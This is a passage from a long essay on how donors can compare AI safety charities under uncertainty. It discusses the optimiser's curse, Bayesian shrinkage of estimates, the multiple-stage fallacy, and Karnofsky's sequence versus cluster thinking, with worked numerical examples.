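A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate chooses worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a ranking of 15 "grounded" and 15 "speculative" charities. Both kinds had the same spread of true values, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million, but the errors had a standard deviation of 50 for the grounded charities and 200 for the speculative ones. Over ten thousand runs, a speculative charity came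 top 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage, which multiplied the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, did better still, and the donor then chose correctly between the two kinds about 75% of the time.

These results depend on the assumption that true value varies equally among both kinds of charity. The weight an estimate deserves depends on the ratio of e to s, so if both the errors and the true differences between charities are twice as large in one field, estimates in the two fields deserve the same weight. An advocate of AI safety donations could accept titotal's mathematics and reply that AI safety groups differ far more in value than malaria charities do.

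Errors shared by several estimates also do less damage when a donor compares AI safety groups with each other, because a step common to all the groups, such as the probability that AI is dangerous, cancels out. Ranking charities by gut feeling doesn't avoid the curse either because, as titotal points out, people who do so also make errors and pick the charity that comes out on top, and their errors may well be larger.

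### The same example in powers of ten

Charities' impact per dollar differs by factors more than by fixed amounts, and a normal distribution describes this poorly. Karnofsky suggested applying his formula to logarithms. If 1× is what the median charity achieves per dollar, then on a base-10 logarithmic scale 0 means 1×, 1 means 10× and 2 means 100×. If the prior is lognormal, meaning normal on this scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about two-thirds of charities lie between 0.1× and 10×.

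Suppose a speculative charity has an estimate of 100× that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, while a well-studied charity has an estimate of 10× with a typical error of a factor of two.

| | Speculative | Well-studied |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 100× | 10× |
| Standard deviation of error (powers of ten) | 2 | 0.3 |
| Weight on the estimate | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Median after shrinkage | 2.5× | 8.3× |
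| Expected value after shrinkage | 21× | 10× |

The medians support Karnofsky. The speculative charity's estimate shrinks from 100× to about 2.5× (from 2 to 0.4 in base-10 logarithms), while the well-studied charity's stays near 8×. The well-studied charity has about a 71% chance of being the better one.

A donor who wants to do as much good as possible on average should compare expected values, though, and these rank the charities in the opposite order. The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median, by a factor that grows quickly with the remaining uncertainty. On this scale the factor is 10 to the power 1.15 × v, where v is the variance left after shrinkage. It is about 8 for the speculative charity, where v is 0.8, and only about 1.2 for the well-studied one, where v is 0.08. The speculative charity's expected value is higher because it has a small chance of a very large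 effect, including a chance of about 4% of achieving more than 100×.

Under this prior, even a charity picked at random, with no estimate, has an expected value of 14×, which is more than the well-studied charity's 10×. This is because a few outstanding charities account for most of the total value, and the careful estimate makes it very unlikely that the well-studied charity is one of them. Anyone who finds this result absurd has a reason to doubt that the true values of charities vary so widely.

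### The reply on behalf of existential risk charities

The longest reply to Karnofsky is *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, paid for it and had an obvious interest in the conclusion. Kaas begins by showing when Karnofsky is right. Suppose a donor thinks that a research centre has a 50% chance of producing value 1, a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing value 100, and otherwise produces nothing. The outcome worth 1 contributes 0.5 to the expected value and the outcome worth 100 contributes 0.01, a ratio of 50 to 1. An analyst now reports that the value is 100. The analyst is right half the time and otherwise names one of the three values at random, so this report is four times as likely if the value is 100 as if it is not. The ratio falls to 50 to 4, so the outcome worth 1 still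 contributes far more to the expected value.

The conclusion depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000. If the donor had started with a 1 in 100 chance of the spectacular outcome, that outcome would contribute eight times as much as the modest one after the same report. Kaas argued that a prior counts decisively against existential risk charities only if it gives them an extremely low chance of having a large impact, and that nobody has grounds for setting that chance so low. A normal distribution, for example, makes a value ten standard deviations above the mean about 10²² times less likely than the mean, which practically rules it out in advance.

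Carl Shulman had already tested the normal prior against history. Vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones, and smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution in farming did far more good than ordinary projects. Under a normal prior, such successes are almost impossible. Shulman also derived an absurd conclusion from the prior, in what he called the Charity Doomsday Argument. If humanity has a good chance of a long future, then some cheap work to prevent extinction, such as tracking asteroids, has been immensely valuable. Under the prior, no charity can be that valuable, so humanity must not have a good chance of a long future, which is a prediction that beliefs about charities can hardly justify.

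Karnofsky conceded that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable and said he had used it for simplicity, but he thought a lognormal prior was defensible. He did not accept the doomsday argument, because the risk of extinction might be low, or many scattered efforts might reduce it without any single charity making a decisive difference.

Kaas then tried a simpler model in which an estimate is either right or completely wrong. Salamon's estimate of eight lives saved per dollar was roughly 10,000 times better than international aid, which Kaas took to save one life per $1,000. Even without counting future generations, donations to reduce AI risk would therefore do less good than aid only if the estimate had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Karnofsky had rejected this method in the case of the mugger because the probability stays fixed however large the estimate becomes.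 The method is reasonable for a single estimate if the donor has good grounds for the probability, but it is unsafe as a general rule because anybody can produce a larger estimate.

### What Karnofsky did and did not claim

In a comment under Kaas's post, Karnofsky said he had always agreed with its title. He was arguing against charities whose whole case is that the stakes are so high that any chance of success justifies funding them. Kaas accepted that such a case is not enough and that donors must investigate each group. Karnofsky accepted that strong evidence could overcome a very low prior. For example, when someone announces a random number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, a single sentence moves the listener from near-certain disbelief in that number to belief. The two still disagreed about how much evidence an existential risk charity needs, and probably about whether the institute had it.

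Karnofsky also said that his prior covers how good one action is relative to others, not the number of lives it saves. A donation to a health charity may have lasting indirect effects, for instance through economic growth, and some of them may reduce existential risk. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked at Open Philanthropy, made the same point in the discussion. If ordinary good deeds can shape the distant future, a charity that works directly on existential risk need not be astronomically better. Kaas found this plausible but guessed that direct work would still be better, because so few people were doing it. The argument narrows the gap between AI safety and malaria nets, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two AI safety groups.

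Karnofsky reported that he had redone his analysis with lognormal distributions, using the correct formula for the mean, and that "the picture didn't change much". Whether this is so depends on the spread of the prior. If his rule that the error is as large as the estimate is applied in powers of ten, and the prior's standard deviation stays at 1 (a factor of ten), the expected value still peaks, at about 22× for an estimate of roughly 500×. It then declines slowly towards 14× as the estimate grows, so even a wildly extravagant estimate leaves the charity no worse than one picked at random. If the prior's standard deviation is only a factor of 2.7, the expected value peaks at about 2.2× and declines towards 1.6×, so no rough estimate can make a charity look outstanding.

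Karnofsky tests a prior by asking whether the probability of achieving at least X falls faster than X rises. If it does, larger claims deserve less weight unless better evidence supports them. Kaas worked through a power law, a distribution in which the probability of achieving at least X is proportional to 1 / X^α. With α = 1.5, a charity that is 100 times as good is 1,000 times as rare, so the evidence for it must be ten times as strong to count equally. The need for stronger evidence disappears as α approaches 1. Below 1, a random charity has infinite expected value under the prior alone, and the mugger's threat works again. Karnofsky rejected such priors for this reason. Kaas replied that a probability should come from a model of the world rather than a wish to avoid strange decisions. Kaas is right in principle, but a donor can't get guidance from a model that produces infinite expected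 values.

### What is known about the spread

The best data come from global health. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) describes Ord's analysis of about 100 health interventions in poor countries. The best was around 50 times as cost-effective as the median and around 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, and the distribution was roughly lognormal. For a hundred draws from such a distribution, these ratios imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 0.8 powers of ten.

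That is enough to reverse the ranking in the invented example again. With a prior standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1, the speculative charity has an expected value of about 5× and the well-studied one about 9×. Their expected values are equal at a standard deviation of about 0.83. A donor would have to know the spread of true values quite precisely to say which charity is better, and nobody knows it that precisely even in global health.

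More recently, Dickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, fitted a power law to a newer set of 93 global health interventions. It fitted well, with α at about 1.11, but so did a lognormal distribution. If α is 1.11, an intervention ten times as good is only 13 times as rare, so a large claim would need hardly any extra evidence. However, the data are estimates of cost-effectiveness, and errors make estimates more spread out than the true values. Dickens's simulations suggest that the true distribution has a thinner tail. Ord's ratios probably overstate the true spread for the same reason, which would favour the well-studied charity further.

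### Where a prior for AI safety could come from

None of this data is about AI safety, and it isn't clear that it applies there. Karnofsky raised the same difficulty for health. The prior for a deworming charity might come from other deworming charities, from health charities in general, or from everything people do to help others, and nobody knows the average for any of these. For an AI safety group, the candidates might be other AI safety groups, scientific research or political campaigns. The health data also describes types of treatment rather than organisations.

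In a comment on Karnofsky's post, David Barry showed how much the spread in charities' cost-effectiveness matters. Suppose the best charities treating a certain parasitic disease save a life for $100, which puts them in the top 5% of such charities. The typical charity then saves a life for $260 if the middle 95% span a factor of ten in cost-effectiveness, and for $4,500 if they span a factor of 10,000.

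One could try to infer the spread of true values for AI safety groups from the estimates. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. Suppose that estimates for many groups have a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, and that the typical error, judged by comparing different people's estimates of the same group, is 0.8. The variance of the true values is then 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, which is a standard deviation of 0.6, and each estimate should get a weight of 0.36.

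Few AI safety groups have two independent estimates, however. Trazzi's TikTok clips have two, which differ by a factor of about 20, but one was Trazzi's own. This method also misses errors that all the estimators share. If they all overrate technical research, their agreement will make the estimates look more accurate than they are. titotal argues more generally that good data on true effects exist mainly where uncertainty is already low.

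A lognormal prior also gives no probability to charities that do harm, which matters more in AI safety than in health. Ord raised this objection to lognormal priors in general. To address it, Shulman suggested to Kaas multiplying a thick-tailed positive quantity, for the scale on which a group operates, by a normally distributed one centred on or near zero, for whether it does good or harm. Under such a prior, learning that a group is very influential raises the estimate of how much good or harm it could do, but doesn't raise its expected value much until there is evidence that its influence is good.

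General arguments might set the centre of the prior. Karnofsky expected philanthropy to be somewhat efficient, so donors would already have taken the most spectacular opportunities. He also said that many actions had looked enormously valuable in back-of-the-envelope estimates, but few had turned out to be. Kaas replied that donors had reasons to overlook AI risk, since experts disagreed about it and it sounded absurd, and that a few failures are weak evidence against a kind of project that has a 10% chance of success. Kaas's point about neglect was stronger in 2013 than it is now, when funders expect to give nearly $2 billion in a year. Some parts of the field may still be neglected, but that has to be shown for each part.

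### Using a prior without counting it twice

Even a well-chosen prior can make an estimate worse if the estimate already includes it. Someone who writes 0.05 for the chance that a group's research works has probably thought about how often research fails. If a donor then shrinks the result because research usually fails, the donor counts the same doubt twice. Kaas made this objection, and Karnofsky agreed that each reason for doubt should count once. Double counting can be checked for in a chain of probabilities, because the person who builds it can say which steps are based on how such projects usually turn out and which are judgements about this group alone.

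GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimiser's curse. titotal reports that GiveWell instead adjusts particular inputs, such as multiplying the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence for higher incomes comes mostly from follow-ups to one experiment. GiveWell also runs a fund limited to programmes backed by many randomised trials. AI safety donors can't copy that restriction because hardly anything in the field would qualify.

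Karnofsky and Amodei did not intend the formula for routine use. Amodei said it showed why rough estimates mislead, and that its inputs were too hard to quantify to make precise corrections. Karnofsky preferred to state his intuition openly, because he thought it drew on much more experience than he could write down. Barry answered that some people's intuitions are wrong, and that writing out the prior at least shows where two people disagree. Coverage Critic (2019) later connected Karnofsky's argument with the optimiser's curse, which Karnofsky's post does not name.

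The formula is easiest to use when two estimates are about equally noisy, because the centre of the prior then doesn't affect the comparison. In the first section, the estimates were 15 microdooms per $1 million for group A's research and 30 for group B's policy work. If the weight of 0.36 applies to both, group B's lead shrinks from a factor of 2 to 2^0.36, or about 1.3. Group B is still the better choice if nothing else separates them, but a 22% chance that another donor would fund it anyway is now enough to cancel its lead, down from 50% before shrinkage.

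## The case against judging an organisation by a chain of stages

Shrinkage adjusts only the result of a chain, whereas Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't judge a project by multiplying the probabilities of stages at all. He had to defend part of this view in 2013, when donors asked about his own institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the LessWrong thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Peter Wildeford, then called Peter Hurford, asked why people claimed that MIRI had a medium chance of success, and what success meant.

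Yudkowsky defined success as building a "Friendly AI", meaning an advanced AI whose effects are good for humanity, though he would also be content if others succeeded with MIRI's work. His main reason for hope was that almost nobody else was trying, so a small group could make a large difference. One commenter expected MIRI to make progress but not to succeed, because it had only one chance and was racing against people with the easier task of building AI of any kind. The same commenter put the chance that MIRI would prove valuable, given a good future, at more than 10% and perhaps 50%. These views are compatible because the estimate assumes a good future. If a good future has a 5% chance, for example, even the 50% estimate implies only a 2.5% chance that the future is good and MIRI proves valuable.

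Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, strongly disagreed with combining a high probability of doom with a large share of the credit for MIRI if humanity escapes. He listed several ways humanity could escape without MIRI being decisive. People could control AI that is only slightly smarter than they are, since its designers can test copies of it, read its internal states and alter its desires. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under fifty years, a few hundred such AIs running 1,200 times as fast could do it in less than a month. And if a small group could solve the problem in decades, much of the AI research community could solve it far sooner once the danger became visible.

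Part of the dispute was about what "valuable" meant. Another commenter would have called MIRI valuable if it got influential people to take the problem seriously a couple of years earlier. Shulman counted only futures in which humanity survives because MIRI existed. He thought even a 10% chance of that was much too high, because AI might be too far off for MIRI's work to matter, its approach might prove irrelevant, others might do the same work later, and some of its research might speed up AI development.

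He still thought MIRI was worth having. Donors fund laboratories working on a malaria vaccine even though most won't invent one. World output was about $80 trillion a year, so a 10% chance of averting an existential catastrophe would be worth trillions of dollars, and a charity can merit funding at far lower odds. Shulman noted that the world had spent more than $100 million on asteroids, where the risk of a dinosaur-killing impact is about one in 100 million per year. If that money protects humanity for a century, it buys one microdoom for $100 million. To match that, a group that spends $1 million has to remove only a hundredth of a microdoom, which is one ten-millionth of 10%. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million, so a chance of that size is no reason to suspect a Pascal's mugging. Such comparisons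 can show that a group meets a minimum standard for funding, but not that it is better than another group.

### Comparing plans without absolute numbers

Shulman told Yudkowsky that donors had other uses for their money, so they needed an estimate of MIRI's chance of success. It would have to cover when advanced AI arrives, how competent other institutions are, how useful MIRI's research is and how much of it others would duplicate. Yudkowsky replied that donors didn't need such an estimate, because they could compare how plausibly each plan leads to an acceptable outcome without absolute numbers. In his experience, people who get anywhere meet good and bad surprises and succeed by routes they did not foresee, which a list of steps written in advance would leave out. He preferred to ask whether there was a better way to attack the hardest part of the problem, or a better course of action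 that didn't need somebody else to perform a miracle.

Yudkowsky was not asking donors to fund MIRI on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. In *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, he wrote that he would not take on a long-term project with a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world, and that if no project had better odds, somebody should start one. He saw no problem with a single dollar making a tiny difference to a large effort, as long as the whole route to a good outcome had a reasonable chance. He also called it sensible to compare two groups by how much they add to the probability of a good outcome per dollar. So he accepted some arithmetic, but in the MIRI thread he resisted putting an absolute figure on distant success.

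This may be enough for two groups with similar plans, because the steps they share cancel out. But the donors Shulman had just met in England were choosing between very different options: the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, GiveWell's recommended charities (to help GiveWell grow and study more causes), and a fund that would invest the money until better opportunities appeared. He asked Yudkowsky which would have been better in 1960: ten smart people working on Friendly AI for the next twenty years, or a billion dollars, a large movement and several research teams starting in 1990. The answer depends heavily on when AI arrives.

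Yudkowsky answered that he would rather have both and had already diverted some resources to a new organisation that teaches rationality. He found the discussion much more useful once Shulman named actual alternatives. Another commenter agreed with Shulman that probability estimates were worth the effort for people choosing between several ways to reduce AI risk.

Yudkowsky also argued that the kind of reasoning that makes MIRI's success look impossible would have ruled out Apple and Google. Shulman thought start-up statistics, combined with the judgement of leading investors, would have done reasonably well, giving Apple a medium chance of doing nicely and between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of enormous success. He was more troubled that Yudkowsky's opinions on many separate questions, such as the difficulty of AI, the competence of other researchers and the productivity of MIRI,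 all pointed towards a larger impact for Yudkowsky himself. Writing out the steps makes such a pattern visible, though it doesn't show which opinions are wrong.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky later gave a name to one way in which chains go wrong. In the multiple-stage fallacy, someone lists many stages that must happen before an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference website, people can do this to almost anything, including things that actually happen. The entry describes three errors:

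- People judge later stages without properly assuming that the earlier ones happened. Even those who know the rule find it hard to change their beliefs as much as they would if they saw the earlier stages happen.
- They are reluctant to give high probabilities, so every added stage pushes the result down.
- They leave out alternative routes to the same outcome.

The main example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver said Trump had to survive six stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

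By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's reasoning, his chance was then 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, not a candidate who had already won several contests. The market price implied roughly an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. People who have read about overconfidence hesitate to write down probabilities that high. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass the sixth stage.

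The error in the last two stages explains only part of the shortfall. Replacing their combined 25% with 75% raises the forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%. In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver said that 2% or 5% had been too low but 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. With the last two stages still at 75%, a forecast of 10% to 15% requires probabilities of about 60% to 67% for each of the first four.

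Silver himself mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model. Morris (2016) explains in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver and his colleagues had turned subjective odds into percentages because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and there was too little data for a model. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he also thought it hard to judge a probabilistic forecast by a single event, though he conceded that the early forecasts were overconfident. Sam Wang, a rival forecaster, called the six stages a wrong path in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*.

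Yudkowsky concluded that if even Silver couldn't make this method work, nobody should try, and called it "a doomed methodology". One election is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and many people who had never thought about stages were also surprised by Trump's nomination.

### The same errors in a chain for one organisation

Estimates for AI safety groups are more prone to the first error than Silver's was, because outsiders often don't know how good a group is. Suppose a research group must produce three results in turn. A donor thinks it equally likely to be a strong group, which achieves each result with probability 0.9, or a weak one, which does so with probability 0.1. Before any results are in, each has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying these figures gives 12.5%. But a group that achieves the first result is probably strong, which makes the later results more likely. The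 correct conditional probabilities are 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89, and their product is 36.5%, nearly three times as much.

Yudkowsky found the second error in Salamon's chain of 80% × 80% × 40% × 30%. He thought the first two figures were suspiciously close to the middle, as often happens when people unconsciously try to sound reasonable. He put the probability that humanity would build advanced AI well above 80%, and thought a 20% chance of surviving AI without safeguards was very generous. But even raising both figures to 100% only increases the result from about 8% to 12%, because neither 80% figure can be too low by more than a factor of 1.25.

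The last figure, the 30% chance that current work is what saves humanity, matters much more. Yudkowsky called it arguably too low, because even if MIRI collapsed and somebody else succeeded, MIRI would probably have contributed to that success. A critic replied that a donor needs the probability that humanity survives if MIRI gets the money and dies if it doesn't, which the critic thought should be very low. If it is 0.3% instead of 30%, the chain gives 0.08%. Reluctance to write extreme numbers can therefore also make a chain's estimate far too high. This is the greater danger for many AI safety groups, because the decisive steps in their chains are very unlikely and people may write 5% when they should write 0.05%.

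The number of steps can also distort a donor's ranking of groups. Suppose two groups have equally good plans, each with a 53% chance of working. The first describes its plan in three steps, each with a true probability of 81%, and the second splits each of these into two steps of 90%. A cautious donor who assigns 75% to every step gives the first plan a 42% chance and the second 18%. The second group ranks lower because it described its plan in more detail. Using the same number of steps for both groups helps, provided that each step covers a similar share of the plan.

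The estimate for Group A in the first section leaves out an alternative route. It includes a 30% chance that the group's research agenda is relevant, and counts no impact in the other 70% of futures in which AI is dangerous. But researchers can change their agenda. If the group would do so in those futures and then have a 1% chance of success instead of 5%, with the later steps unchanged, this route adds 70 microdooms to the original 150. Yudkowsky's remark about unforeseen routes is strongest here, since a donor who looks only at the current agenda undervalues a group that adapts well, though almost any group can claim to be adaptable.

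### Replies in defence of chains

Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate ridiculous and egregious. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered him point by point. His steps had been conditional from the start. For instance, he had estimated the chance of his cryonics company going out of business given that society had not collapsed. He saw only one main route to revival, scanning the brain and running it on a computer, because he gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance. His first version had listed so many miscellaneous reasons for failure that they added up to 75%, but he had since fixed this. He had not looked for extra stages as a sceptic might, since he wanted cryonics to work, and he had decided before making the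 estimate what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine surprising early steps as vividly as if they had happened, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he thought two bad examples were weak evidence against the method. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying the share who get through each stage, and he said this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count how many people get through each stage, which a donor to an AI safety group usually can't do. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues instead that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, and its author is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct. A handful of examples cannot settle this, and laboratory experiments on splitting judgements are a better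 guide.

The product rule is a theorem, so correct inputs give the correct probability for the whole route, but there may be other routes to the outcome. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a chain of premises to estimate the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. He discusses the same biases and treats his product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false. But he argues that a direct guess, or an estimate with very few steps, can hide how many things must happen together, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. To test his estimate, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of things going well, and tried to make his probabilities consistent. A year after publishing the report, he put the overall risk at more than 10%.

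Donors can make a similar check by working backwards from a direct guess. Suppose someone gives MIRI a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe but thinks there is only a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. This person must then believe that, if AI is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that the research is relevant, that it works, that developers use it and that nobody else would have done it in time. Few people would give an estimate that high if asked for it directly. Yudkowsky would reject the 20%, but the check still shows which belief the 10% depends on.

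People can easily claim that their steps are conditional without making them so. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog recently estimated the risk of human extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%, by multiplying the chances that each of five reasons for hope fails (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8). He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, said he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones, and pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good but argued that the blogger had still made all three errors. The blogger had defended his uncertainty partly by taking an "outside view" of each step, judging it by general experience. Harms objected that a step deep in a chain concerns a very particular world, for which general experience is a poor guide. If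 someone assumes a 99% chance of surviving superhuman AI in each of the next hundred years because 99% sounds reasonable, the risk of extinction comes to 63%.

Harms also named routes that the five stages omit, such as people using AI to commit some horrific act. The blogger had estimated misuse separately at 8%, about three times his 2.6% for misalignment. Of the two figures, 2.6% is the relevant one for a group that works only on misalignment, but it would be far too low for a group that works on both dangers.

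### The reverse error

Adding up routes can make a probability too high, just as multiplying steps can make it too low. Suppose an AI safety group might help by seven routes, including publishing a useful method, training researchers and advising a government, and a donor gives each a 10% chance of working. Adding these chances gives 70%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. But all seven may depend on the same thing, such as whether AI companies and governments listen to outsiders. If there is a 20% chance that they do, and each route then works independently half the time, each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 20%.

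People who argue like this seldom add up the probabilities. They say that a group has many ways to have an impact, and listeners assume that the total probability is high. The claim that any future success would owe something to MIRI is persuasive because there are so many ways to owe something to an organisation. Shulman's case against MIRI's importance also relies on a list of alternatives. Several of them, including control of early AI systems and a late mobilisation of researchers, could fail together if AI advances too quickly for people to react.

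Someone who suspects such an overlap can make the shared condition a separate first step, then estimate each route's chance assuming that condition holds. Inconsistent figures are also quick to spot, because the chance that at least one route works can't be lower than the chance of the most likely route or higher than the sum of all the routes' chances. In the example, that range is 10% to 70%, so the donor's view of what the routes have in common matters more than the exact figure for any one of them.

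## The case for judgement, with numbers as one input

Some people who like building chains of estimates still won't base a decision on a single chain. Karnofsky explained why in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). GiveWell was then building the research programme that became Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and needed a way to compare options as different as malaria nets, farm animal welfare and work on global catastrophes.

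### Two ways to reach a decision

Karnofsky uses the term "sequence thinking" for making a decision with one model of the world. The donor splits the question into parts, makes a best guess about each, and accepts whatever the guesses imply. A chain of conditional probabilities is a typical case. In cluster thinking, the donor looks at the choice from several perspectives, notes which option looks best from each, and gives more weight to the perspectives that seem more reliable. One perspective might be a detailed calculation, and another the crude observation that similar plans have usually failed.

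Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives the vaccines save per dollar, then halves the figure in case the evidence is overstated and halves it again for doubts about the organisation. The sequence thinker cuts the estimate for the space charity four times: by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer the vaccines, and by 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better track record. The cuts divide the vaccine estimate by 4 and the space estimate by 8,000. The space charity still has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach by counting everyone who might one day live in space.

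A cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses the vaccines. The vaccine charity's calculation is impressive and probably not far wrong, so it counts for a lot. The space charity's calculation is more impressive but could easily be wrong, so it counts for little, however large its result. Expert opinion, track record and the quality of the organisation all favour the vaccines, and the donor is fairly confident in each of these considerations.

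The two methods differ mainly in this limit on the influence of any one uncertain argument. In Karnofsky's example, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. Limiting an argument's weight doesn't require giving its conclusion a low probability, so the donor can choose the vaccines without deciding how likely space colonisation is. Karnofsky calls a view robust if more information and thought probably wouldn't change it, and the two methods agree when a calculation is robust enough.

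Karnofsky admits that the limit can look strange. A donor who applies it might give equal weight to the claim that one charity is better run and the claim that the other's goal is 200 billion times as important. This is less of a problem when comparing two AI safety groups, because they share a goal and estimates of their impact rarely differ by such factors. In the invented example from the first section, the chains put group B's policy work ahead of group A's research by a factor of two. A cluster thinker would count this as weak evidence for group B, and then ask which group has the better staff, which has delivered what it promised, and what well-informed people think of both. Two or three robust points in group A's favour would outweigh the chains, and might still do so if group B were ahead by a factor of 200.

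### Why several weak reasons might beat one calculation

One bad input can make a chain's result badly wrong. In an example Karnofsky mentions, the economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics to be worth buying and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If every figure were 65%, the product would be about 1.3%. If one of the ten should have been 1 in 100,000, that product is too high by a factor of 65,000. Karnofsky expects forgotten conditions and overestimated probabilities to make unusual plans look better than they are. Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy makes the result too low, so it isn't obvious whether a given chain will be too high or too low. Neither argument supports relying on one chain alone.

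Karnofsky also points out that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let any one of them dominate. If one component disagreed with the others by a factor of 10 billion, the programmers would look for a bug. Combining weak evidence can help. If a donor has five independent signals about which of two groups is better, and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right 84% of the time.

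The gain depends on the signals being independent. If three of the five repeat one well-known researcher's opinion, those three always form the majority, and the donor is right only 70% of the time. This is a serious problem in AI safety, where funders, advisers and researchers often know each other and read the same forums. A donor may hear praise for a group from a grantmaker, a blogger and a friend without learning that all three got their view from the same person.

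Karnofsky also expects most of the good that donations do to come from effects nobody has thought of, which a list of steps can't include. He thinks expert opinion and common-sense rules are often better guides to these effects. He adds that people who rely on sequence thinking tend to settle on a best guess and act on it, while cluster thinkers see most uncertain choices as close and keep investigating. He concedes that he could not give convincing examples of this pattern.

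He thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it exposes assumptions and produces ideas that conventional wisdom would reject. He had at first dismissed worries about global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but later decided that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realised. Limiting the weight given to uncertain arguments can therefore delay the acceptance of a good one. At GiveWell, he said, calculating cost-effectiveness had probably helped more by making staff clarify and debate their views than by showing which charities were better. He used sequence thinking while investigating and relied on cluster thinking for most final choices.

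### Attempts to evaluate many groups

People who try to evaluate AI safety groups with numbers have tended to end up relying on judgement, even when they hoped not to. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed around a dozen organisations concerned with the long-term future, to see how useful a quantified format would be. He left out most technical AI safety research groups because another annual review covered them. For each organisation he listed the questions one would have to answer to estimate its impact, and gave tentative answers. He did not produce figures that could rank the organisations, which would have required quantifying every remaining uncertainty and converting each group's work into a common unit.

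Sempere got furthest with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as nuclear war, because it had published a model of its own impact. The model gave about a 95% chance that an extra dollar for this work would do more good than an extra dollar for AI safety. Sempere put in his own guesses and got about 50%. Dickens warned of this sensitivity to made-up inputs in the thread that Trazzi started. Sempere still appreciated having a model to disagree with. His main remaining doubt was whether the organisation was competent, and on that he had only colleagues' mixed impressions.

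For the forum LessWrong, Sempere roughly equated 100 votes on posts with two weeks of a researcher's time, so the 40,000 votes cast in 2020 represented about 17 years of research, from a site with a staff of about six. He used this figure only to check his intuition. At the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, he sorted researchers by whether he thought their work was valuable, and counted about 5 who passed, 4 he was unsure of and 14 who failed. Commenters called this almost unfairly subjective. He found it hard to trace how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, influenced policy, and he relied on Open Philanthropy's continued funding of it. A donor who then treated Sempere's opinion and Open Philanthropy's grants as two signals would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

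*‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, the anonymous attempt from May 2025 mentioned in the first section, took about 20 hours and stopped earlier. It began with more than 50 organisations and grouped them by aim. "Guarding" groups develop checks that AI models must pass, through testing or policy, while "robustness" groups develop methods to make the models themselves safe. The evaluator then focused on robustness work aimed at AI much more capable than humans, partly because outsiders find it hard to assess. They found 13 non-profits doing this work, six of which were openly seeking donations.

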